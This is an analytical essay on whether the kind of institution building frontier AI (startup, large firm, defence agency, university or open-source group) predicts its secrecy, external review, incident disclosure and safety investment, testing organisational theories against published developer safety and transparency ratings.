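# Does the type of institution that builds frontier AI predict its safety practices?

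## Which institutions build frontier AI, and what would it mean to predict their safety practices?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes more computing power than most organisations can pay for, and in late 2026 the builders are mostly companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A defence ministry could join them by funding its own model, as governments once funded their own nuclear reactors and bombs. So could universities and volunteer groups, which already train smaller models.

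Many people would guess that a military laboratory hides its accidents, for example, or that a startup cuts corners to survive. These guesses amount to a claim that institution type predicts safety practices. Here, "safety practices" means how much a builder keeps secret, how much outside review it accepts, which incidents it discloses and how much it invests in safety. Testing the claim requires defining which builders belong to each type and what "predicts" means.

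### Five types of builder

A defence agency is a government body with a military or intelligence mission that builds AI or directs its development. A large firm is an established company for which AI is one business among several, so older products can fund it. A startup is a company founded to build AI, with no older business to fund it. An academic body is a public or nonprofit university or research institute whose main output is research. An open-source collective is a loosely organised group that builds models in public, usually without a conventional corporate owner.

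We classify developers as startups or large firms by their origin and income, not their size. Size might also explain how a developer behaves, and if we included it in the definition of type, we couldn't separate the effects of the two.

| Type | Developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defence agency | None known at the frontier |
| Large firm | Google (with Google DeepMind), Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, Nvidia, IBM, Amazon, SpaceX (with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) |
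| Startup | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral |
| Academic body | Tsinghua University, the Allen Institute for AI and others, mostly with smaller models or as partners of companies |
| Open-source collective | None known at the frontier |

The best count of models by type of institution comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It uses a list of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, selecting those that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, academia produced one, industry and academia together produced five, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Tsinghua University has four models in the count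 and the University of Illinois has three, but nearly all of those must be joint work, since only one model that year was purely academic.

"Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so the companies' share of frontier models is probably even higher. The list would also omit a classified model in a defence agency, because Epoch AI can include only models it knows about.

Almost all frontier models come from companies, so records of AI developers can be used to compare startups with large firms, but little else. The evidence on defence agencies, academic bodies and open-source collectives is partly indirect. It comes from smaller models, from what governments do with AI they buy, and from other hazardous work, such as pathogen research and nuclear technology.

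### Developers that fit badly

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019, according to its *Built to benefit everyone*. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, which is a company that has pledged to balance its shareholders' interests against a public good. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Foundation's stake is worth $130 billion and that Microsoft owns 27% of the company. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California also give the nonprofit a veto over new model releases. The public benefit corporation trains the models, and it is a startup by the definition above.

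Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, with a trust in place of the charity. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a majority of its board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz (2026) read the full filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

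Anthropic joined the Nasdaq exchange in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It would now count as a large firm in a classification based on access to capital. Its legal form, a public benefit corporation, also reveals little about what kind of institution it is. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the eyewear company Warby Parker has the same form. Experts in the report say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

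Some laboratories, such as Google DeepMind, sit inside listed companies. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models as Google's. Elon Musk's xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and became part of a listed company when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the change of name in July. Ratings of xAI therefore describe a startup in 2025 but part of a large firm by late 2026.

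Until recently, DeepSeek could fairly be described as a hedge fund's AI company. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his fund, High-Flyer, according to *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (Griessel, 2026). In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan in its first round with outside investors, including around 20 billion from Liang personally (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). A second round followed, and company records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) show that the new investors include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom.

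DeepSeek is still a startup rather than a state company, though the state is among its shareholders. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites media reports that state capital supplied 27% of the second funding round. The investors in that round together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a shared partnership, so the state's share is a little under 5% of the company. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the partnership, and keeps control.

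Governments also fund models built outside any company. Spain's ALIA family of models, for Spanish and the country's regional languages, is a public project with a civilian purpose. None of the five types covers a civilian government laboratory. Grouping it with the universities, based on its purpose, seems better than grouping it with the defence agencies, based on its funding.

These cases matter for the comparison because there are so few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic alone produced 26 of the 87 industry models of 2025. If a difference between startups and large firms disappears when those two are moved from one category to the other, the difference came from those two companies, and we can infer little from it about startups in general.

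### Who builds a model and who may download it

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Companies, rather than open-source collectives, build most of these models, including Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba), Nemotron (Nvidia) and Kimi (Moonshot). OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models but not those of its flagship models, so one developer can have different release policies for different models.

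Stanford HAI records how a model is released separately from who built it. In 2025, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding a copy. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release.

Developers can also release a model's weights without disclosing its training code or data. They released 80 of the 95 models without training code. In an openness index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Stanford HAI reproduces, only two models, both from research institutes, earned any points for disclosing their pre-training data (the text a model learns from first). Meta's, Alibaba's and Nvidia's open-weight models scored zero on that item.

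### Four practices and the evidence for them

Secrecy here means that a developer withholds information, which can hide hazards. The evidence for it is mostly a list of what developers have not disclosed. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. It also warned that outsiders are less able to audit development and validate safety claims when training code is missing.

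Guarding a model's weights is a safety measure, because anyone who steals them has the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards. A developer that keeps everything secret may therefore be protecting the public or itself, and a single score for secrecy would not distinguish between these motives.

It helps to distinguish keeping information from thieves from keeping it from inspectors. Stanford HAI's list of responsible-AI properties defines security as protection against cyber threats and misuse. It separately defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to inspect a system and verify how its makers trained and operated it. A developer can have both by giving inspectors access to information it protects from theft. If it refuses inspectors too, the risk of theft is a much weaker excuse, though each extra person with access could leak the information.

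External review is the examination of an AI system or its developer by people the developer does not control. Good evidence of it includes the reviewers' names, the access they had and whether they could publish without permission. A line in a launch announcement about consulting "outside experts" is weak evidence. The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic are borderline cases. OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release, which an outside tester normally cannot do, but it owns a very large stake in the company it would be judging. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Both are better classed as part of a company's own governance.

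Incident disclosure means telling a regulator or the public about accidents, near misses and harmful model behaviour. The relevant evidence is a report from the developer itself, which incident databases don't measure. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review submissions drawn from journalism and other sources, recorded 362 cases in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that its coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects news reports automatically in many languages and has lately averaged 326 incidents a month, nearly as many as the other database found in a year. These counts depend too heavily on the method of collection to rank developers by candour, and a developer may have many entries simply because it is famous.

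Safety investment covers the staff, money and computing power a developer commits, and the delays it accepts, to reduce risk. Budgets, headcounts and postponed launches are evidence of it, but statements of concern are not. Some real sacrifices don't count either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave safety and alignment work as a reason for not selling shares to the public in 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, but this postpones a share sale rather than a model. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, which would count here only if the money went towards reducing the risks of AI. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press in the ABC News story that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly, and that test is a good one for all four practices.

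### Prediction, cause and outcome

Suppose there are twenty developers, ten large firms and ten startups. Eight large firms and two startups are in a country whose law requires developers to report incidents, and all ten obey it. The other ten developers are in a country with no such law, and none of them reports incidents.

Eight of the ten large firms now disclose incidents, as do two of the ten startups. Someone who knew nothing about the developers and had to guess which ones disclose would be right half the time. Someone who knew each developer's type could guess that only the large firms disclose and be correct for 16 of the 20, so type predicts practice fairly well. But someone who knew each developer's country would be right every time, and learning the type as well would add nothing, so country explains the whole effect.

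A forecaster who knows only that a startup will build the next leading model can reasonably use the pattern to predict how much the startup will disclose. But a government that steered AI development towards large firms to get more disclosure would be wasting its effort, because a startup that grew into a large firm without moving to another country would report no more than before. The pattern would also disappear as soon as the second country passed the same law.

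Real developers differ in many such ways at once. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of how much developers disclose, gave IBM 95 points out of 100 in 2025 and xAI 14. Stanford HAI reports that developers tend to score higher if they release open models, sell to businesses, publish transparency reports or are signatories under the EU's AI Act. None of these traits is an institution type, although some may be more common in one type than in another.

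A high disclosure score doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer can publish its training data, test results and a long safety framework (its rules for which capabilities trigger which precautions) and still release a system that helps someone make a weapon. Test results also depend on how models are tested. Several frontier models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" on the AILuminate benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers used prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Conversely, a secretive developer might have a well-behaved model that outsiders can't check.

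Safety practices are a stand-in for safety outcomes, which are hard to compare directly. The catastrophes that worry people most have not happened, and the record of incidents reflects press coverage as much as developers' conduct. There are reasons to think practices are a useful stand-in, since outside reviewers can find faults that a developer missed and a published accident report can warn its competitors. But researchers have still largely not measured how closely practices track actual safety in AI.

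## Why might the type of institution affect how careful it is?

An institution's type could affect its safety practices by influencing where its money comes from, who pays for an accident, how established its staff's routines are and who may inspect it. Economists and sociologists developed the main theories, mostly to explain something other than safety, such as why new businesses fail or why nonprofit nursing homes exist. Applying them to AI developers therefore requires a further inference.

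### Investors and lawsuits

A company earns nothing from a model until customers can use it. Extra months of testing cost revenue and may let a rival launch first, so pressure to make a profit tends to reduce investment in safety. It also gives companies a reason to keep training methods secret, since rivals could copy them, and to stay silent about incidents that might deter customers. External review is more compatible with profit because some customers demand it. For example, a bank may want independent test results before it gives a model access to its accounts.

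A large firm can cover the cost of a delay with income from older products, while a startup may need to launch on time to raise its next round of funding. In *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, Ruef (2002) observed that high-technology startups had come to rely on dramatic fundraising and early product announcements, and that their backers were likely to leave at the first signs of weakness. He also cited an estimate that over half of internet startups would run out of capital within two years. Such a company has a strong reason to keep quiet about an incident. This description has fit Anthropic less well since its record share sale.

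The threat of lawsuits encourages a company to take care, but the company can lose no more than its assets. Economists call a company "judgment proof" if its assets would not cover the harm it might cause, and *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this weakens its incentive to take care. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The expected cost to everyone is *x + p(x)h*. If the company's assets *a* are smaller than *h*, its own expected cost is only *x + p(x)a*. Each extra dollar of care then saves the company less than it saves the public, so the company spends too little on care.

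Suppose that a round of testing costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. A firm with several billion dollars would buy it, because the firm would have to pay for the whole accident. A startup with $100 million can lose no more than that, so the testing saves it only $1 million in expected damages, and it will skip the testing if it cares only about money.

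Insurance doesn't fully solve this. In one of Shavell's examples, someone buys $100,000 of liability cover, and seven-tenths of the premium pays for $70,000 of damages that this person could never have paid. Going without insurance can therefore be rational. People who buy it have less reason to take excessive risks, but they may become less careful if the insurer can't monitor them well.

This mechanism depends on a company's assets, which only partly match its institution type. Anthropic began as a startup but has a great deal to lose. A large firm can reduce its exposure by leaving risky work to a subsidiary or supplier with few assets. The damage from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, so even the richest would have too little incentive to prevent it.

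Large firms also have more reputation to lose, since a chatbot scandal could drive away customers for Google's other products. Liability and reputation together should lead large firms to invest more in safety than startups do. Their effect on external review is less clear, because a favourable report helps to show that the firm took care, while an unfavourable one could help someone suing it. Large firms may also have more reason to conceal incidents, unless they expect the story to leak.

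### New organisations

In *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted in 2000), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organisations are more likely to fail than old ones, which he called the liability of newness. People in a new organisation have to learn unfamiliar roles, work with strangers and find resources quickly, and they have few established routines.

Those problems could easily affect safety. A young AI company may not have decided who can halt a training run or where an engineer should report a strange test result. It would then disclose few incidents, partly because nobody had recorded them. It would also have little money for safety and few staff with time to help outside reviewers. The theory makes no clear prediction about secrecy.

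Most studies of the liability of newness used registers of established firms, which miss ventures that die before they register. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, used a US survey that screened 31,845 people in 2005 to find those just starting a business. They found a much higher risk of early failure than previous research had. What founders did later, such as raising more money and establishing routines, mattered more for survival than most of their starting conditions. A startup's disorganisation may therefore be fairly easy to correct.

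But failure here means the business closes, not that it causes an accident. A startup might close because it spent too long on safety, while a reckless rival survived. A better argument for a link to safety comes from Ruef's summary of the theory, which says that young organisations perform unreliably and struggle to account for their actions. A developer that can't explain its decisions will have trouble satisfying a reviewer or writing a useful incident report.

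Age may also harm an organisation. Ruef describes a "liability of senescence", in which rules accumulate and leaders become entrenched, making the organisation less effective. There is also a "liability of adolescence", in which initial money and goodwill protect a new organisation for a while, and the risk of failure rises as they run out. If financial strain leads organisations to cut corners, a well-funded AI startup might be more dangerous a few years after its founding than at the start.

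All of these theories are about an institution's age, and its type is only a rough guide to that. OpenAI counts as a startup but is more than ten years old, and a large firm can set up a new AI laboratory whose staff barely know each other.

### Nonprofit status

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure", which happens when buyers can't judge what they are paying for. A family may not be able to tell how well a nursing home treats a relative, so a dishonest owner could charge for good care, provide bad care and keep the difference. A nonprofit can make a surplus but can't distribute it to owners. Its managers therefore gain less from cheating, and customers can treat its legal status as a sign of quality.

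Users can't see how a developer trained or tested an AI model. Under Hansmann's theory, a nonprofit developer should therefore invest more in safety than a for-profit one and have less reason to conceal its methods or incidents. But it might face less external review if customers accept its nonprofit status as a substitute for inspection.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that contract failure explains the behaviour of donors but not of customers. The argument about donors may apply well to AI safety. Someone who funds a laboratory to protect the public from dangerous AI can't easily check that it does so, much as someone who pays for food aid abroad can't easily check that it arrives. Chatbot subscribers mostly want a good product, so this problem probably matters less to them.

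*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, criticizes the theory more directly. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and it rejects the comparison between what their managers personally gain from cheating. A nonprofit's scientists may also take risks for reasons other than money, such as wanting to be the first to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work), and rules about distributing profits don't prevent that.

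Nonprofits appear in more than one of the five types. Most universities are nonprofits, and so is the foundation that controls OpenAI. But Hansmann's restriction doesn't apply to OpenAI's outside investors, such as Microsoft.

### Defence agencies, universities and collectives

A defence agency doesn't need to please investors, so it could in principle delay a system for years to make it safer. But it can classify its work, which protects it from spies but also excludes most independent reviewers. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that secrecy and compartmentalisation make thorough monitoring of safety unlikely. He adds that narrow military and bureaucratic interests may go unchallenged without public debate. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US defence analyst, came to believe that senior officials usually put re-election, avoiding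 blame and other political goals ahead of preventing public harm.

Sovereign immunity, the rule that people can't sue a state without its consent, also weakens the pressure that lawsuits put on government agencies to be careful. The US Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many claims over negligence by federal employees, but it exempts decisions that involve policy judgement. The decision to deploy a risky AI system might well be exempt, in which case an agency would have less to fear from an accident than a company would, though its officials could still lose their jobs.

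These mechanisms predict high secrecy, little external review and little public disclosure, with an uncertain effect on safety investment. They apply less clearly if the agency buys its AI rather than building it. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines cases including the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS McCain and the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and argues that software choices by procurement officials and defence contractors contributed to the risk of accidents. A defence agency that buys a model may similarly inherit problems from the company that built it.

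Universities reward researchers for publishing, which should make them less secretive than companies. Peer review also exposes their papers to outside criticism, but a journal's reviewers don't inspect the laboratory. A researcher gains little from publishing an account of a near miss and may lose a grant over it. Responsibility is often unclear too. A professor runs the project, students do much of the work, the university employs the staff and a separate body provides the money, so each can assume that another is paying for safety.

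Anyone can read an open-source collective's code and discuss its faults in public, but nobody has to. A collective without an owner also has no obvious person to report an incident, fund a safety team or pay damages. It is therefore likely to keep very few secrets and invest very little in safety. Stinchcombe's theory may not cover some collectives, such as volunteers who assemble to train one model and then disperse, because he excluded groups that form on the spur of the moment for a short-run purpose.

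### Why the types might become alike

All these mechanisms might matter less as the AI industry matures. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in a new field start out varied but grow more alike, even as each tries to change itself. They called this process institutional isomorphism and identified three causes.

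Political pressure and the need for legitimacy make institutions more alike (coercive isomorphism), as when a law makes every developer report incidents. Institutions also copy each other when they are uncertain (mimetic isomorphism). A company that doesn't know how to write a safety framework may borrow most of a competitor's. Shared professions also make institutions more alike (normative isomorphism), because researchers with similar training move between laboratories and bring the same ideas about acceptable testing with them.

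DiMaggio and Powell linked isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in a field to become alike, to dependence on centralised resources, technical uncertainty, ambiguous goals and professional staff. Frontier AI developers have all of these, so if the theory is right, differences in practice between startups and large firms will probably shrink over time. Defence agencies might remain different, since a government can exempt them from laws that bind companies.

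Developers with similar safety policies may still behave differently. For example, two companies could publish nearly identical safety frameworks while only one ever delays a release over safety concerns. Sociologists use "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its staff do. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a growing recognition that organisations respond differently to the same pressures.

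Schneiberg and Clemens explain that institutional theory attributes an organisation's behaviour to its context rather than to its own characteristics. Startups and large firms might then behave differently only because they face different laws or customers, as in the example of the twenty developers.

### Can a careful organisation prevent accidents?

Even a developer that tries hard to be safe may fail. Two schools of accident research disagree about how much an organisation can do to prevent accidents.

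The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable, though perhaps rare, in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. Tight coupling means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack to correct a mistake.

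High-reliability theory is more optimistic. Its proponents studied organisations with good safety records, including air traffic control and US aircraft carriers, to find what they had in common. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that Sagan drew from this research, such as leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training and authority for the people closest to a danger to act on it.

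Sagan compares what the two theories imply about three common safety strategies:

- Backup systems can compensate for a failed part. They also make the whole system harder to understand, and one hidden fault may disable several backups at once.
- An organisation can learn from its mistakes. But leaders have an incentive to blame junior staff, because firing an operator costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this and avoid reporting incidents.
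- Discipline and a strong shared culture can make people reliable. They can also make people dismiss outsiders, worry too much about the organisation's reputation and cover up errors.

Sagan adds a political element to Perrow's theory, arguing that some people in any large organisation care more about output, their unit's budget or their own careers than about safety. His book *The Limits of Safety* tests both theories on cases involving US nuclear weapons, including the Cuban missile crisis (reviewed in Purcell, 2004). Sagan's conclusions are closer to Perrow's.

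*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that both theories are flawed. It points out that the near misses Sagan collected could show either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked. Perrow's theory also makes wrong predictions about which industries are most prone to accidents. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Mining and oil refining, which he placed lower on those scales, have worse safety records.

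The optimists chose poor test cases too. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft that give controllers time to fix mistakes. Researchers studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could often delay a landing or divert a plane. These organisations may have been reliable because their tasks allowed some slack.

Leveson and colleagues attribute much of the problem to classifying whole industries instead of examining how engineers designed each system. Sorting AI developers by institution type could repeat that mistake. If the important factor is whether a safety team can stop a release, checking this for each developer would be better than inferring it from the developer's type.

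If high-reliability theory is right, an institution's type matters when it affects training, stable staffing or leaders' priorities. That would favour defence agencies and established firms over startups and universities, whose students leave every few years. If normal accident theory is right, a given AI system would be about equally prone to accidents whoever ran it, and any large organisation might hide its incidents.

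### Predictions for each type

The table compares each type of institution with the others. "Mixed" marks a practice on which two mechanisms would have opposite effects. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, the entries in each column should become more alike over time.

| Type | Secrecy | External review | Incident disclosure | Safety investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agency | Very high: classification | Low: few outsiders have clearance | Low: secrecy and fear of blame | Mixed: no investors to please, but little liability |
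| Large firm | High: rivals could copy its methods | Mixed: a report may help or hurt in court | Mixed: lawsuits discourage it, the risk of leaks encourages it | High: more to lose and other income |
| Startup | High: rivals could copy its methods | Mixed: customers want proof, but staff lack time | Low: nervous investors and few routines | Low: short funding and fewer assets at risk |
| Academic body | Low: careers depend on publishing | Mixed: peer review of papers, but not of laboratories | Mixed: no profits to protect, but grants at risk | Mixed: no owners to pay, but unclear responsibility |
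| Open-source collective | Very low: public code | Mixed: anyone can look, but nobody has to | Mixed: public discussion, but nobody responsible for reporting | Low: no owner to fund it |

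## What do ratings of AI developers show when they are sorted by type?

The mechanisms described above predict that large firms invest more in safety than startups, and that universities keep fewer secrets than companies. Researchers have rated AI developers on related practices several times since 2017, though usually not to compare types of institution. Sorting the developers' scores by type gives a first test of these predictions.

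### Surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US research group, ran two early surveys of projects trying to build AGI, recording each project's institution and attention to safety. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects and found that corporate projects were more likely than academic ones to be active on safety. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 through a wider search, which added sources including the business database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub.

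Fitzgerald and colleagues coded each project from its publications, website and press coverage. They classified its host as an academic institution, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation or none, and listed two hosts for a few projects. They rated a project "active" on safety if it had dedicated safety efforts, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issue without dedicated work, and "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken. They found too little public information to rate 38 of the 72 projects on safety.

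Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) were rated active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic projects (38%) and 3 of the 4 purely nonprofit ones (75%). Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that academic projects in particular had done little about safety, but the academic share was only about seven percentage points below the corporate share.

Companies and universities together had 24 engaged projects out of 55, or 44%. If type made no difference, we would expect about 5.7 of the 13 academic projects to be engaged, and 5 were. If one more professor had mentioned safety on a project website, universities would have been ahead, at 46%. Randomly shuffling the labels "corporate" and "academic" among the 55 projects would produce a gap at least as large as the real one about three times in four.

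The nonprofits' 75% is even less reliable because it is based on only four projects. Seven projects had no institution, which makes them the survey's nearest equivalent to open-source collectives. Fitzgerald and colleagues don't give a figure for these seven, but 28 of the 30 engaged projects are in other categories, so at most two of the seven were engaged.

Companies also differed among themselves. One cluster was engaged with safety and said it aimed to benefit humanity, while another, mostly small companies, was not engaged. Many of the small companies entered the data only in 2020, when private corporations made up 29 of the 39 newly listed projects. This may be why the corporate lead looks so slight in the second survey.

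Fitzgerald and colleagues' results are a poor guide to current developers. The field has changed greatly since 2020, when two of the four largest projects were academic attempts to simulate a brain, both based in Lausanne, and the other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer. Fitzgerald and colleagues also left out most work on deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models, unless a project said it was trying to build AGI. They searched Alibaba and Amazon carefully and found no AGI project at either.

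### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent rating of safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public material and a voluntary company survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six domains, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The grades convert to numbers on the US university scale, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F.

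| Company | Type | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | Startup | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Large firm | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Large firm | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | Startup | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Large firm | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | Startup until 2026 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Startup | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Startup | 0.33 | F |

If xAI counts as a startup, the three large firms average 1.40 and the six startups average 1.21. Large firms lead, as the theories predicted, but only by about a fifth of a grade. Startups hold the top two places and the bottom three.

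Type explains about 1.2% of the variance in the companies' scores. The average score of all nine companies is 1.27, and the squared distances from that average add up to 5.72. If every company had scored exactly the average for its type, the sum would be 3 × (1.40 − 1.27)² + 6 × (1.21 − 1.27)², or about 0.07. Dividing 0.07 by 5.72 gives the 1.2%.

Randomly assigned labels would usually explain more of the variance than the real ones do. If someone chose three of the nine companies at random and called them large firms, the labels would explain an eighth of the variance on average. But nine companies are too few to rule out a real difference. If they are treated as a sample of possible developers, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.3 points in favour of startups to 1.7 points in favour of large firms, so a difference of a whole grade could exist without showing up in these data.

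The large firms' small lead also depends on classifying xAI as a startup. xAI merged with SpaceX only a few months before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Counting it as part of a large firm lowers the large firms' average to 1.21 and raises the startups' to 1.32, which puts the startups ahead. Type then explains only about 0.5% of the variance.

Moving Anthropic and OpenAI to the large firms changes the result far more, and a classification by access to capital would probably put them there. With xAI left among the startups, the large firms would average 1.83 and the startups 0.58, and the grouping would explain 60% of the variance. Access to capital might improve safety practices, but adding the two highest scorers to any group would raise its average, so the idea needs testing on other data.

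Comparing Z.ai with Alibaba is more informative than comparing the averages. Z.ai is a startup and Alibaba is a large firm, yet their scores differ by 0.01 and their grades are identical in five of the six domains. Both are Chinese, and neither has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes both ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

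Good and bad conduct are also found across types of developer. Two startups (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two large firms (Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported.

### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better measure of secrecy because it covers only what a company discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. The average score was about 41.

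Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and seven did. They researched six others themselves, chosen for their importance, and did not score the remaining ten. The table sorts the 13 scores by type and by who prepared the report. It lists xAI as a startup, which it was in 2025.

| | Large firms | Startups |
|---|---|---|
| Company submitted a report | IBM 95, Google 41, Amazon 39, Meta 31 (average 52) | Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, OpenAI 35 (average 58) |
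| Researchers prepared the report | Alibaba 26 | Anthropic 46, DeepSeek 32, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 (average 25) |

Overall, the five large firms average 46.4 and the eight startups 37.1. Type explains 3.8% of the variance, again less than random labels would explain on average. Wan and colleagues also found that established firms scored higher. Their text lists xAI as an established firm, but the average they report for that group is correct only if xAI is excluded. Moving xAI from the startups to the large firms changes the averages to 41.0 for large firms and 40.4 for startups.

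IBM has an even bigger influence on the large firms' average, which is 34 without it, below the startups' average. IBM earned every point available for disclosing the resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

Large firms may also score higher because more of them submitted reports. Four of the five did, compared with three of the eight startups. Among companies that submitted a report, startups scored higher, and among the rest the two types were about equal. Preparing a report lets a company disclose things it had never published, and companies can also challenge their first scores. Those exchanges raised scores by almost 10 points on average, about as much as the gap between large firms and startups. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's effort considerably affects its score. But companies that are already open may also be more willing to prepare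 a report, so effort may not explain all of the difference.

#### Customers, open weights and industry membership

Whether a company focuses on business customers predicts its transparency much better than its type does. Wan and colleagues classed a company as business-focused if it sold access to its main model through an API but had no consumer app on Google's app store. The four business-focused companies (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) have an average transparency score of 68, compared with 29 for the other nine. That split explains 62% of the variance in scores.

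Knowing whether a company is a large firm or a startup adds little once we know whether it focuses on business customers. The two business-focused large firms average 67 and the two business-focused startups average 69. Among the other companies, large firms average 33 and startups 27. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model.

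All four business-focused companies submitted their own reports, which could have inflated their scores. That can't fully explain the gap, because the three other companies that submitted reports average only 36. Selection may also exaggerate the gap. One company refused to take part, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. If secretive business-focused companies tended to decline, the ones left in the sample would look unusually open.

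Open weights have a weaker link with transparency. The five companies whose main models were open-weight average 50, while the other eight average 35. But that difference comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three open-weight companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, average only 30, though their open-weight models are much better known.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit for frontier AI safety and security. These five companies scored between 31 and 46, and their average of 38 was slightly below the average of 42 for the other scored companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. This roughly fits DiMaggio and Powell's theory of isomorphism, since these three large firms and two startups face similar pressures.

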